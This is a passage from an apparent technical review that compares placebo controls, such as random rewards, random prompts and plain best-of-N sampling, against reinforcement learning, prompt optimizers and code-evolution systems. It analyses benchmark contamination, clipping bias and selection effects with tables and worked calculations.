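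Kiegeland and Kreutzer (2021), in *Revisiting the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*, replied with a wider set of experiments. They gave one model further training on the same collection of text it had already learned from, and had another adapt to that collection after learning from a different one. These are the BLEU scores:

| Reward | Familiar text | Unfamiliar text |
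|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 34.12 | 20.35 |
| Constant | 34.13 | 20.35 |
| BLEU | 34.24 | 22.62 |
| BLEU minus its running average | 34.40 | 24.53 |
| BLEU, comparing five samples per sentence | 34.68 | 27.08 |

On unfamiliar text, the informative rewards improved scores by 2 to 7 points, while the constant reward didn't improve them. Yet the constant reward sharpened the model's distributions more than the plain BLEU reward did, raising the average probability of the top word by 115% compared with 89%. Sharper distributions therefore can't explain the gains in this experiment.

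The constant reward made translations worse at the usual learning rate, so the 20.35 in its row is presumably the score of the untouched starting model. At a learning rate ten times lower, the constant reward raised the score by an average of 0.09 points, about 4% of the gain from the plain BLEU reward.

The two papers' results conflict less than their conclusions do. In Choshen and colleagues' experiment, the real reward produced a gain of only 0.42 points, and Kiegeland and Kreutzer also found that no reward added much on familiar text. When a real reward can add little, a placebo can easily match it. Still, Kiegeland and Kreutzer's constant reward gained almost nothing even on familiar text, so Choshen and colleagues' result may depend on the details of their training run.

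### Coin flips and wrong labels on MATH-500

A placebo reward for GRPO has to vary between responses. GRPO compares responses within a group, so a constant reward cancels out and the model never changes.

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO and varied only the rule for scoring a response 1 or 0. The disputed starting score discussed above comes from their MATH-500 results. The table gives the paper's reported gains.

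| Reward | A response earns 1 if | Gain (points) | Explained share |
|---|---|---|---|
| True answers | its answer is correct | 29.1 | |
| Majority vote | its answer is the starting model's most common one in 64 tries | 27.1 | 93% |
| One example | its answer is correct, with only one training question | 26.0 | 89% |
| Wrong labels | its answer is the starting model's most common one, on questions where that answer is wrong | 24.1 | 83% |
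| Random | a coin lands heads | 21.4 | 74% |
| Format | it contains a box with something inside | 13.8 | 47% |

Only the coin-flip reward carries no information about the response. A majority vote is often right when the model is reasonably good, so it is an easily obtained substitute for true answers and hardly a placebo.

Wrong labels can also reward useful reasoning. Suppose the correct answer to a question is 42 and the model usually answers 24. If 24 is the label, a response earns the reward only by reaching a readable answer of 24, which may take most of the right reasoning. Shao and colleagues suggest that this is why wrong labels help. By contrast, a reward for any response that doesn't answer 42 could go to a response with no answer. When another group trained the same model on arithmetic with such an inverted reward, its performance collapsed. So the 24.1-point gain from wrong labels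 doesn't show that the direction of the reward is irrelevant.

Like the length-only reward that Singhal and colleagues used, the format reward trains on a surface feature alone, without any true answers. Some of its 13.8-point gain could come from formatting, since it trains the model to put something in a box. But the format reward stopped helping when the researchers also required responses to contain no Python code, even though it still rewarded boxes. This suggests that boxes alone were not responsible for the gain, although banning code may have reduced correct answers enough to hide a gain from formatting.

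The one-example result comes from repeating another group's method. The reward correctly separates right from wrong attempts, but only for a single question. A model can't learn much mathematics from one answer, so an explained share of 89% implies that most of the gain from thousands of labeled questions did not depend on having so many.

Small differences between the placebos mean little. Interconnects' *Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5*, which co-author Nathan Lambert wrote for the first release in May 2025, reports gains of 24.6 points for true answers, 19.8 for format and 15.8 for coin flips. The format reward therefore produced 80% of the true-answer gain in May but 47% in June, when its gain was smaller than the coin flip's.

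### Other models and newer questions

The same rewards did much less for models outside the Qwen family. When Shao and colleagues repeated the training on eight more models, the two general-purpose Qwen2.5 models improved with every reward except the coin flip. The two OLMo models improved substantially only with true answers and stayed roughly flat with coin flips and wrong labels. The Llama models mostly stayed flat or got worse. One-example training and a method that rewards agreement with the majority answer on the test questions also produced strong gains on Qwen models and often none on others.

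OLMo's gain from true answers therefore needed the information in the reward. A researcher who had tried the placebo only on OLMo would have concluded that RLVR depends on correct labels, the opposite of what they would have concluded from Qwen2.5-Math alone.

The gain also depends on the test. On AIME 2024, rewarding coin flips or wrong labels raised the score by 10.2 points in each case, compared with 15.3 for true answers. On AIME 2025, true answers had a clear advantage, and the other rewards changed the score by between −0.4 and 4.5 points. A gain of 10.2 points is only about three questions, but the contrast is suggestive because the 2025 questions appeared after the developers had collected the models' training data.

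### How clipping could turn noise into learning

GRPO penalizes responses that receive no reward, so the fact that most rewarded answers are right does not explain why a usually correct model would improve under random rewards. If 12 of 16 responses are correct, a fair coin rewards about six of the correct ones and penalizes the rest of them.

The general argument takes one line. Let A be a response's group-relative reward in GRPO. Without clipping, the average update from freshly sampled responses is

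E[A × ∇ log π(y)] = E[A] × E[∇ log π(y)] = 0

Here π(y) is the probability that the policy gives response y. The expectation splits into two factors because the coin flip doesn't depend on the response. The first factor is zero because these relative rewards always average to zero within a group, and every response has the same chance of being rewarded. Individual updates aren't zero, so the weights still move, but in no preferred direction.

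Clipping can break this balance. GRPO usually makes several updates with one batch of responses. After the first update, each token has a ratio r, its new probability divided by its probability when the model wrote the response. GRPO then maximizes

min(r × A, clip(r, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A)

where ε is typically 0.2, so the clip function replaces any ratio below 0.8 with 0.8 and any ratio above 1.2 with 1.2. Suppose A is +a or −a with equal chances. There are three cases:

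| Ratio r | Update if rewarded | Update if penalized | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.8 | +a∇r | 0 | +½a∇r |
| 0.8 to 1.2 | +a∇r | −a∇r | 0 |
| Above 1.2 | 0 | −a∇r | −½a∇r |

A positive multiple of ∇r raises the token's probability, and a negative multiple lowers it. So, on average, clipping pulls a token's probability back whenever it has moved too far in either direction.

Clipping becomes one-sided for tokens that the model is almost sure of. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a token with an old probability of 0.85. Its upper limit is 0.85 × 1.2 = 1.02, which is impossible to reach because probabilities can't exceed 1, but it can fall to its lower limit of 0.68. Clipping can therefore stop the token's probability from falling but never from rising. The same is true of any token that starts above 1/1.2, or about 0.83. A token that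 starts at 0.5 has limits of 0.4 and 0.6 and can reach both. Over many updates, random rewards could strengthen whatever the model was already almost certain about.

To test this, Shao and colleagues removed clipping in three ways. They switched it off in the code, or changed one of two batch sizes so that the model made only one update per batch and every ratio stayed at 1. Coin-flip rewards produced a gain of about 21 points with clipping, but no reliable gain in 650 steps without it. Some of the runs without clipping improved and others got worse, depending on the random seed.

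### The dispute over clipping

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, repeated the coin-flip training on Qwen2.5-Math-7B and got nearly the opposite result. Their runs without clipping often improved, while runs with it sometimes got worse. Clipping never affected more than 0.2% of tokens. They calculated that the ordinary part of the training signal was at least 17 times as large as the correction from clipping, and concluded that the model can't be learning from clipping bias.

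The calculation is weaker evidence than the runs because it compares typical sizes, and the ordinary part points in random directions and largely cancels over time. The total from random pushes grows with the square root of the number of updates, while the total from a steady push grows in proportion to that number. A push one-seventeenth as large could therefore catch up after about 17², or roughly 300, updates if it always pointed the same way, and training runs of this kind last for hundreds of updates.

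Both groups found that unclipped training with coin flips is erratic and sometimes raises the score substantially. They disagree about whether clipped training reliably raises it too. As evidence that it does, Shao and colleagues tried coins that landed heads 70%, 50%, 30% and 0.1% of the time, and all four runs eventually gained 15 to 20 points. That is hard to attribute to luck, though other details of the set-up could be responsible.

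Chen and colleagues also measured entropy, which is high when a model spreads its probability over many responses. Entropy fell during training with clipping and rose without it, and scores could improve in both cases. Kiegeland and Kreutzer similarly found that sharper distributions did not reliably improve translations. On a harder training set of past AIME problems, Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score fluctuated without a clear trend.

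Their most surprising result came from R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a Llama model trained on the written solutions of a stronger reasoning model. Unclipped training with coin-flip rewards raised its MATH-500 score from 65.6% to 76.6% within 100 steps, before the updates grew out of control around step 150. Clipped training also helped. So placebo gains also occur outside Qwen models. Some of the improvement may have come from more responses finishing within the researchers' limit of 8,192 tokens, since models of this type write at length.

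To explain why strong models benefit more, the paper calculates how much useful signal a coin flip destroys. Take a group of G responses of which n are correct, and add up the centered rewards of the correct ones. With true rewards, the total is

n × (G − n) / G

For 16 responses, the original signal is 4 if half are correct and 1.75 if 14 are. Replacing the true rewards with coin flips removes all of this signal on average, whether the model is strong or weak. The smaller loss for strong models is therefore no reason to think they are more likely to improve, though Chen and colleagues treat it as one. The calculation does help explain why strong models' scores fluctuate less, since the loss also varies less when nearly all responses are correct, but it doesn't identify anything that would raise the scores.

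The question remains open. Chen and colleagues also cite work by Oertell and colleagues, who found that training with random rewards did not consistently improve reasoning and sometimes harmed it. They attribute the reported gains to features of the algorithm and the evaluation. The first version of Spurious Rewards left the exact mechanism to future work, but the February 2026 revision presents clipping bias as the explanation.

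### What the model already knew how to do

A random reward carries no information about how to solve a problem, so any real improvement must draw on something the model could already do. Shao and colleagues found one candidate, reasoning in code. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote Python code in 65% of its MATH-500 responses, although it had no way to run the code. Asked for the distance between the points (2, −6) and (−4, 3), it wrote a short program and, without running it, gave its output as 10.816653826391969. That number was accurate, and the model's final answer, 3√13, was correct.

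The model was right 60.9% of the time when it wrote code and 28.0% of the time when it didn't. Training with the placebo rewards raised the share of responses with code to around 90% or more, and the coin flip eventually brought it to 95.6%. If accuracy with and without code had stayed the same, that shift would have raised the score to

0.956 × 60.9% + 0.044 × 28.0% ≈ 59.5%

That is a gain of about 10 points, just under half of the 21.4 reported for random rewards. The estimate is rough because the questions the model first answered without code may have been harder or easier than the rest. The researchers also compared individual questions before and after training. Averaged over the rewards, 58% of the gain came from questions on which the model had switched to code.

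Direct interventions support a causal role for writing code. Telling the model to use Python raised its score by 15 points. Training it with a reward for any response containing the word "python" made it write code more than 99% of the time within 20 steps, and its score rose by at least as much as with the prompt. Qwen2.5-7B is less accurate when it writes code, and the Python prompt lowered its score by 19.4 points. Most of that model's gain from training came from no longer writing code.

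But code can't be the whole explanation. Rewarding wrong labels only in responses without Python improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B as much on MATH-500 as rewarding them in any response, although it helped less on harder tests. Rewarding true answers also still helped when the reward excluded code. With the ordinary true-answer reward, the model used code more at first, then less as its answers without code became more accurate. Code use did not fall this way with the placebo rewards, so similar final scores can come from different kinds of learning.

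### Had the model seen the test?

Wu and colleagues propose that the model was recalling answers. To check, they gave models only the first 60% of each question and asked them to continue. One MATH-500 question begins "For how many positive integers n > 1 is". Given roughly that much of the question, Qwen2.5-7B wrote the rest word for word and then solved it. The table shows how often two models completed the last 40% of a question exactly.

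| Test | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6% | 3.8% |
| AMC | 42.2% | 0% |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0% | 0% |
| AIME 2025 | 0% | 0% |
| LiveMathBench (May 2025) | 0% | 0% |

Qwen2.5-Math-7B also gave the right answer to 53.6% of the truncated MATH-500 questions, compared with 2.0% on LiveMathBench, which is newer than the model. This is strong evidence of contamination, meaning that the model's training data included many MATH-500 questions, probably with solutions. Interconnects had suggested a milder form, in which the model was trained on the same questions with different numbers, but the exact completions indicate that it was trained on many of the originals.

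A model can remember a test without that memory being the cause of the placebo gains. To test whether it was the cause, Wu and colleagues wrote a program that generates new arithmetic problems. The program starts with whole numbers up to 100 and fractions, squares and cubes made from them. It then joins shorter expressions with a random operation until the calculation has the required number of steps. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 700 problems with five steps or with ten, and tested it on 300 others.

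The answers are often long decimals that a model almost never gets exactly right, so the true reward gave partial credit:

reward = 1 − 0.5 × min(|a − b|, 1) − 0.5 × min(|a − b| / |b|, 1)

Here a is the model's answer and b is the correct one. (The paper adds a tiny constant to the last denominator to avoid division by zero.) If the correct answer is 200, an answer of 201 loses 0.5 for being a whole unit off and 0.0025 for being 0.5% off, so it earns 0.4975.

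The model improved steadily with this reward and eventually beat the best of 16 attempts by the starting model. When the reward came from coin flips or wrong labels, the model stayed about where it started or made small, unstable gains, which faded when the problems went from five steps to ten. The information in the reward therefore accounted for nearly all of the improvement on these problems.

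Wu and colleagues conclude that contamination is the main cause of the placebo gains on MATH-500. Their experiment makes that likely but doesn't rule out other causes, because long decimal arithmetic differs from competition mathematics in ways unrelated to memorization. For example, writing code without running it may help a model organize a word problem but do little for a ten-step sum. A closer test would use new questions in the style of MATH-500. AIME 2025 comes closest in these studies, and the placebos did poorly there too, but it has only 30 questions.

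Contamination and clipping also conflict less than they appear to in the debate, since contamination concerns what the model strengthens and clipping concerns how. Wu and colleagues use the clipping argument themselves. They find that the model gives high probability to the tokens of correct MATH-500 answers, so clipping would keep those probabilities from falling. In ten-step arithmetic, a typical token has a probability near 0.5, where clipping's upward and downward pulls roughly balance.

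However, contamination alone isn't enough to produce a placebo gain. Chen and colleagues note that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B may also have been trained on the test, yet it gained much less from coin-flip rewards in their runs. They go too far in arguing that their Llama result rules out contamination, because they also report signs that both the original Llama model and its teacher model had been trained on MATH-500.

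Later work has looked for memorized answers inside the network. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) argues that certain layers switch the model from reasoning to recall. For these tests, it counts a question as leaked if the model got it wrong before training and right afterwards. That rule would also include questions the model got right after training because it wrote code or put its answer in a box, so the layers may be involved in more than recall.

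### How much a placebo gain rules out

If rewards from coin flips gain 21.4 points and rewards from true answers gain 29.1, then at most 7.7 points needed the information in the true answers. The true reward may have contributed more than that in practice, because some of the questions that both runs learned to answer may have improved for different reasons, as the different trends in code use suggest. Sampling 500 test questions gives the 7.7-point difference a standard error of about 2.7 points, and variation between training runs adds to that uncertainty.

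Those differences are a particular problem for random rewards, which don't push the weights in a consistent direction. The score in a single run may rise or fall by chance, and picking the best checkpoint afterwards would make some of that chance variation look like a gain. The control therefore needs several runs, with their length chosen in advance.

The experiment also needs more than one placebo reward, because rewarding correct answers can teach format too. If a coin-flip reward gains nothing and a correct-answer reward gains 20 points, most of the 20 points may still come from better formatting. A format-only reward tests for this, and the difference between its gain and the correct-answer reward's gain better measures what the correct answers added.

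The ICML 2026 version of *Spurious Rewards* recommends including random-reward and wrong-reward baselines as a routine diagnostic. They can also expose simple mistakes, such as a faulty answer checker, which Interconnects notes may affect a model in much the same way as a random reward. A team training Qwen2.5-Math with a broken checker could have seen the score rise by 15 points without suspecting a problem.

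The result of training with a random or wrong reward applies only to the model and test that produced it. The gains from these rewards depended on what each model had learned beforehand, and they nearly disappeared in Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, a further-trained version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B. So if a paper reports a gain on Qwen2.5-Math, the researchers have to run the control on that model, because such a reward could fail to improve Llama and still improve Qwen2.5-Math.

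## Do learned prompt optimizers beat random prompts?

Most prompt optimizers repeat three steps. They propose some prompts, score each one on a set of questions, and use the scores or the wrong answers to choose the next prompts. A random-prompt control skips the third step. It draws each prompt without regard to the others' scores and returns the one that scores highest.

A search like this can succeed without learning anything because its gain has two parts:

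gain = (average candidate − starting prompt) + (chosen candidate − average candidate)

A search can improve on the starting prompt even if the average candidate is worse, as long as the candidates vary enough for the best one to be better.

### The best of 160 random strings

In *Strings from the Library of Babel*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2023) used an extreme control, random tokens. They varied only the separator, the text between an input and its label, such as "Answer:" in "This is a good movie. Answer: positive". For each task, they drew 160 random strings from the model's vocabulary, scored them on 64 labeled examples and kept the best. They compared the result with OPRO, an optimizer that shows a language model its earlier attempts with their scores and asks for a better one. OPRO also had 160 candidates, in 40 rounds of four.

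The experiments covered nine text classification tasks and eight models, all now old. The table gives average accuracy over the tasks for five of the models.

| Model | "Answer:" | One random string | Best of 160 random strings | OPRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large | 50.5% | 46.9% | 62.3% | 62.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 69.4% | 60.8% | 75.5% | 76.8% |
| Llama 2 7B | 68.8% | 60.7% | 75.1% | 75.6% |
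| Llama 2 7B Chat | 65.0% | 61.0% | 66.7% | 65.0% |
| GPT-3.5 | 79.2% | 76.3% | 81.9% | 80.3% |

Across models, the selected random strings beat "Answer:" by about 10% in relative terms and came within 1% of OPRO. The gain came entirely from selection, since an unselected random string did worse than "Answer:" on every model in the table. On Mistral 7B, the unselected string scored 8.6 points below "Answer:" and selection added 14.7, for a net gain of 6.1 points, or 82% of OPRO's 7.4-point gain.

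Random strings did not match every optimizer. EvoPrompt uses a language model to combine and mutate prompts. On an instruction-trained Llama model, it averaged 77.1% over seven tasks, compared with 73.7% for the best random strings. Most of that gap came from one task, telling subjective sentences from objective ones, where EvoPrompt led by 15 points.

The winning strings also transferred poorly to other tasks, so a new task would need a new search. When Lu and colleagues applied each task's best string to all nine tasks on GPT-2 XL, the averages ranged from 49.3% to 59.4%, compared with 59.0% for "Answer:".

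### How much of the winning score is real

The highest score in a search is partly luck, because measurement error tends to favor whichever prompt wins. Suppose the candidates' true scores have a standard deviation of s and each measurement has a standard error of e. If both are roughly normal, the winner will appear to beat the average candidate by m × √(s² + e²), but its true advantage is smaller:

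real gain from selection = m × s² / √(s² + e²)

Here m is the expected maximum of that many draws from a standard normal distribution, about 1.87 for 20 candidates. Suppose the prompts' true scores have a standard deviation of 4 points. With 50 validation questions, a score near 50% has a standard error of about 7 points. The best of 20 prompts then appears 15 points better than average and is really less than 4 points better. With 300 questions it appears about 9 points better and is really about 6 points better. (When all the prompts answer the same questions they share some of the error, so the luck is usually less extreme than this.)

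In the random-string paper, Mistral 7B scored 37.8% on the math benchmark GSM8K with the average random string, 38.3% with "Let's think step by step" and 47.3% with the best random string. Some or all of the best string's 9-point lead over "Let's think step by step" could be luck, because the researchers seem to have picked that string using the same test questions they report scores for. The individual scores are multiples of 1/64, which suggests that there were only 64 questions.

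Zhu, Smyth and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, estimated the size of this effect in a live product. Over eight rounds, they tested new prompts for a mental-health chatbot and kept a new one if it beat the current prompt at bringing users back the next day. Chaining the winners' measured improvements gives a 29.4% rise in next-day returns, or 13.2% after a correction for selection.

### Freezing the prompt generator

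Random tokens are a poor source of prompts, so a control for current optimizers should have a language model write the candidates. Chen gives a frozen model a few solved examples, asks it for candidate instructions, and keeps the one that scores best. This method comes from Automatic Prompt Engineer (APE), an early optimizer. APE can also run further rounds of search, but these are off by default because they soon stopped helping.

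The first comparison is with StablePrompt, which trains its prompt generator with PPO. Both versions used Gemma 1.1 7B, a small model, to write the prompts and answer the questions.

| Tasks | Trained with PPO | Frozen generator | PPO's lead (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classification, GLUE and SuperGLUE | 76.7 | 77.1 | −0.4 (−2.3 to 2.0) |
| Classification, BIG-Bench | 57.6 | 57.2 | 0.4 (−0.7 to 1.6) |
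| Open-ended generation, BIG-Bench | 63.0 | 60.7 | 2.3 (0.2 to 4.4) |
| Working out an instruction from examples | 48.7 | 44.3 | 4.4 (0.2 to 8.7) |
| MMLU | 55.9 | 54.1 | 1.8 (1.0 to 2.7) |

PPO made no detectable difference on classification but helped on every other task. It is unclear how much of PPO's total gain the control explains, because Chen gives no scores for an unoptimized prompt on these tasks. On the task of working out instructions, the control matched PPO with a score of 48.6 when it ran for 100 epochs instead of 30. More sampling can therefore replace training on that task, though PPO might have beaten the control again if it had also run for 100 epochs.

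On classification, the control cost about a third as much as PPO, at $1.35 to $1.93 per run compared with $4.76 to $5.96. Its runs took slightly longer, but they used a cheaper GPU, which is enough when there are no weights to update. Reporting only run time would hide this difference in cost.

The second comparison is with GEPA, a popular optimizer with no weights to train. GEPA has a language model read records of failed attempts and rewrite the prompt, a step called reflection. It also keeps several prompts alive at once if they do well on different questions. These are the scores with GPT-4.1-mini:

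| Task | Starting prompt | Frozen generator | GEPA | Explained share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveBench-Math | 55.8 | 59.5 | 64.2 | 44% |
| HotpotQA (questions that need several articles) | 36.1 | 59.0 | 65.0 | 79% |
| AIME 2025 | 40.0 | 48.0 | 48.0 | 100% |
| PUPA (keeping private details out of queries) | 80.8 | 94.1 | 90.1 | 143% |
| HoVer (checking claims against several articles) | 40.3 | 54.7 | 49.7 | 154% |
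| IFBench (following precise instructions) | 48.1 | 51.5 | 49.8 | 200% |
| Average | 50.2 | 61.1 | 61.1 | 100% |

With Qwen3-8B, the control averaged 62.1 and GEPA averaged 62.5, an explained share of 96%. The averages are close because large wins and losses on individual benchmarks cancel out. These are also single runs, so such a close match is a coincidence. The explained share on IFBench means little because GEPA gained only 1.7 points there.

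The control used 55% fewer rollouts than GEPA on average, where a rollout is one run of the system on a question or one call to the generator. But the difference varied by task. On five of the tasks, the control used about a fifth as many rollouts as GEPA. On HoVer it used slightly more, because Chen extended that run after a small one scored 45.7. If the table used the small run instead, the control's average would be 59.6 and there would be no tie. Giving the control GEPA's budget on every task would have been a cleaner test of what reflection adds.

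On PUPA, the control's prompt was both better and simpler than GEPA's. The control's 742-character prompt for removing private details states one general rule. GEPA's prompt is 6,074 characters long and includes special cases, drawn from its failed attempts, that didn't carry over to the test questions.

The control's validation scores were badly inflated. Its IFBench prompt scored 96.7% on the validation questions and 51.5% on the test. Choosing the best of 20 prompts on 30 questions would inflate the score by perhaps 17 points, so the validation questions must also have been easier. On AIME with Qwen3-8B, the prompt selected on the first 15 validation questions scored 46.0% on the test, slightly below the unoptimized prompt, while the prompt selected on 15 random questions scored 55.3%. GEPA also selects by validation score, so it has the same problem.

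### When there is little room to improve

A control can match an optimizer because neither improves on the starting prompt. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Optimization Is a Coin Flip*, ran six optimizers on four tasks with Claude Haiku, three times each. In 49% of the 72 runs, the optimized prompt scored below the plain starting prompt. On Amazon Nova Lite, 14 of the 24 optimizer-task averages were below the starting prompt's, 7 were above and 3 were equal. An optimizer that keeps its highest-scoring candidate can still do worse than the starting prompt if the candidates are poor on average and the validation scores are too noisy to identify a good one.

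Strong reasoning models seem to leave especially little room for optimizers to improve the prompt. *Compile as Hypothesis* (Yang and Li, 2026) tested four families of optimizers, including GEPA, on the reasoning model Qwen3.8-Flash and found no significant gains. GEPA raised the score on a financial analysis task by 0.2 points, but the same prompt's score varied by 0.7 points within a day. On 190 science questions from GPQA, GEPA ran for 28 rounds and accepted no new prompts. On AIME, the model already answered all 60 questions correctly.

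The science questions are the best evidence because the business tasks normally used 5 examples for the search, 8 for validation and 20 for the test, and allowed only a small search. An optimizer with more data might have found a modest gain on the business tasks. Searching could also lower the score. On the financial task, one version, which started from preset rules about the model's weaknesses, fell from about 67 points to 13 or 14 in three of five runs.

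Yang and Li distinguish three reasons for a low score: the model may lack the necessary knowledge, run out of tokens, or misunderstand the required format or instructions. They argue that a prompt can fix only the last. When they limited responses to 150 tokens, every optimizer scored at the bottom of the scale.

Scarce data also favors simple prompts. *MAGE* (2026) reports that with only 30 training examples, well-designed fixed prompts beat every reflective optimizer it tested. A fixed prompt is an even simpler control than random search, though a well-designed one contains much human knowledge.

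Revisions can also do harm. Gong and Wen (2026), in *Why Prompt Optimization Works, and Why It Sometimes Doesn't*, analyzed 2,095 pairs of successive prompts from one optimizer and estimated how the score changed when an edit added a certain kind of text. Four associations survived their correction for testing many at once:

| Text that the edit added | Tasks | Difference in score change |
|---|---|---|
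| Reminders such as "make sure to" | Mathematics | −10.3 points |
| Requests to be brief or simple | Logic | −8.3 points |
| Redundant or irrelevant material | Sequential tasks | −6.0 points |
| Prompts to monitor one's own reasoning | Sequential tasks | +6.2 points |

These are correlations in the optimizer's own history. The optimizer may add reminders mostly when a prompt is already failing, which would make them look harmful even if they had no effect. The mathematics result comes mainly from one dataset, and starting accuracy in mathematics averaged 97%, so edits had much more room to lower accuracy than to raise it. The result for both kinds of text on sequential tasks comes from a single puzzle about the last letters of words. The logic result is the most consistent, as it appears in both logic datasets.

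Zhang and colleagues suggest writing 10 to 20 candidate prompts to check whether a better prompt can raise the score, and skipping the optimizer if the best one gains less than 2 points. This check is itself a small random-prompt control, so it can also mistake luck for a real gain. If 20 prompts are equally good and each score has a standard error of 2 points, the best can be expected to score almost 4 points above the average by chance. Scoring the winner again on new questions would remove this bias.

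### Formats and rules that only feedback reveals

On one of the four tasks in the coin-flip study, all six optimizers beat the starting prompt, by up to 6.8 points. The model could produce the output format that the task rewarded but didn't do so by default. Sampling isn't always enough for such tasks, even though a format is easy to describe. APE, which proposes and selects prompts without learning from failures, gained only 1.3 points, an explained share of 19%. A few solved examples were evidently enough for Chen's frozen generator to guess what PUPA rewarded, but they may not be enough when the scoring rules are less obvious. A trial search like APE's could also have led a researcher to give up on this task under the 2-point rule.

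The one large gain Yang and Li found has a similar explanation, at least in part. With GPT-6 as the model, GEPA raised the financial analysis score from 70.4 to 84.4. GEPA's input included explanations of lost points, and the prompt it wrote had a section that reproduced the judge's scoring rules, such as a required template for the summary. Removing that section lowered the score by 3.5 points. Yang and Li attribute the other 10.5 points of the gain to better instructions for the task.

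That division is rough, because elsewhere the paper gives the evolved prompt a score of 89.1, which differs from its other score by more than the 3.5 points attributed to the scoring rules. Yang and Li also didn't compare GEPA with plain sampling of freely written prompts on this task, so it isn't clear that the 10.5 points required any feedback.

Another way to test the feedback is to make it wrong, as Shao and colleagues did with rewards. Melcer, Chen and colleagues (2025) did this in *Textual Gradients are a Flawed Metaphor for Automatic Prompt Optimization*. They tested optimizers in which a language model compares an answer with the correct one, writes a criticism and revises the prompt. They replaced the correct answers with wrong ones and ran each condition 30 times with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Scores didn't fall significantly on science questions, arithmetic with invented operators or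 logic puzzles about liars. The tests had about a 79% chance of detecting even a large effect, so they could have missed smaller ones.

Melcer and colleagues think the optimizers mostly learn the general form of a task and useful habits, such as reasoning before answering, and that they can learn these even from wrong reference answers. Asking a model to improve the prompt without any data raised scores on the science and arithmetic questions. But feedback led to higher scores than the data-free request on arithmetic and the puzzles, and removing the reference answers lowered scores on the puzzles.

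One of the best learned puzzle prompts told the model that these puzzles always have definite answers and that it should never accept "unknown" too early. The claim was false, but the instruction raised the score because "unknown" was rarely correct. The instruction came from a language-model critic's mistaken feedback, which called for a definite answer to a puzzle that didn't have one. Like a constant answer, the instruction exploits how often each answer is correct, so it would fail on a test with more unsolvable puzzles.

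### Tasks with several steps

GEPA's 6-point lead on HotpotQA is the clearest sign that reflection can help when a system works in steps. The system has to find one article, use it to find another and then combine information from both. A record of the whole attempt can show which search went wrong, while a final score shows only that something failed.

More sampling closed most of that gap with GPT-4.1-mini. When Chen raised the control's budget from 1,020 rollouts to 6,120, slightly below GEPA's 6,871, the control's score rose from 59.0 to 63.7, compared with GEPA's 65.0. With Qwen3-8B, its score fell from 61.3 to 60.3, while GEPA scored 63.3. HoVer also requires several searches, but the control overtook GEPA there with both models once it had a similar budget, so a task with several steps doesn't necessarily require reflection. On LiveBench-Math, a larger budget raised the control's validation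 score but lowered its test score. The formula for selection gains doesn't predict a fall, so the drop may be noise from single runs.

Reflection may give GEPA an advantage by making it better at finding the step that needs work. The advantage probably doesn't come from coordinating the prompts for different steps. In 18,000 evaluations of pipelines with two prompts, Zhang and colleagues found no significant interaction between the prompts, so the best wording for one step didn't depend on the wording of the other.

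If feedback does help with such tasks, simple feedback may be enough. In the benchmark part of their study, Zhu and colleagues compared three ways of proposing prompts for DeepSeek-V3.1. The simplest gives a language model the current prompt and a summary of its errors, then samples new versions at a high temperature. The second also combines and mutates prompts. The third, SAGE, has a team of agents write and run code to diagnose the errors. All three used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to write three candidate prompts in each of ten rounds.

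| Task | Starting prompt | Sampling with an error summary | Combining and mutating | SAGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial formulas | 67.5% | 85.5% | 85.5% | 86.5% |
| Labeling financial terms | 70.7% | 77.5% | 76.2% | 76.5% |
| Multi-step tasks in apps | 63.7% | 78.0% | 79.8% | 79.2% |

Sampling with an error summary gained 92% to 117% as much as SAGE. SAGE had the highest training accuracy on the two tasks where it did not come first, so its deeper analysis partly fitted the training examples. The simple method still uses errors and builds on the best prompt so far, so it is a control for SAGE's elaborate diagnosis, not for feedback in general.

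In *Explore More, Validate Less*, Zhou and Cheng (2026) used reflection to write 100 prompts, checking each revision only on the few questions that led to it. They then scored 20 of the prompts on the full validation set, choosing them either at random or with a small neural network trained on the scores so far. Neither way of choosing was consistently better across five tasks and two models, so the network added no reliable gain over random selection from prompts that reflection had already improved. At least one of the two versions beat all the other methods in seven of the ten comparisons, using 20 full validations to GEPA's 30.

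## Do evolved programs and trained weights beat sampling at the same cost?

Researchers also search for programs and model weights by proposing candidates, scoring them and keeping the best. The best score rises with the number of attempts, even if later attempts don't build on earlier ones. Suppose a model writes programs whose scores are normally distributed with a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 5. On average, the best of 10 programs will score 57.7, the best of 100 will score 62.5 and the best of 1,000 will score 66.2. If an evolved system gets 1,000 attempts and its baseline gets 10, the system will lead by an average of 8.5 points without having learned anything.

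The effect can be larger when the goal is to reach a fixed target, such as a record. If one program in 500 reaches the target, the chance that at least one of 100 independent attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.998¹⁰⁰, or about 18%. With 2,000 attempts, it is about 98%.

Generating the same number of programs doesn't always mean using the same budget. An evolutionary system usually puts earlier programs into its prompt, so each new program takes more tokens than an independent one. A system that requests several programs in one call uses fewer tokens per program than separate calls, which repeat the shared prompt each time. *TurboEvolve* (2026) introduces a system of that kind and compares it with separate calls, matching input tokens, output tokens, total tokens and the approximate number of programs in turn.

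### Evolution on a $20 budget

Code evolution systems keep an archive of programs. They put a few of these into a prompt, usually favoring high scores and variety, and ask a language model for a better version. They then run the new program, score it and add it to the archive. The best-known system, Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, has beaten the previous best results on several mathematical problems. One is to fit 26 circles into a unit square so that the sum of their radii is as large as possible.

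Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026), in *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, compared ShinkaEvolve, an open-source system, with two simple methods on nine of AlphaEvolve's problems. In independent sampling, Gemini 2.5 Pro writes every program from the same prompt and the best one is kept. Sequential conditioned sampling generates programs in rounds of 20. From the second round on, each prompt also includes three programs, with their scores, picked at random from those that ran successfully in the previous round. After ten rounds, it restarts from scratch. Each method had a budget of $20 per problem.

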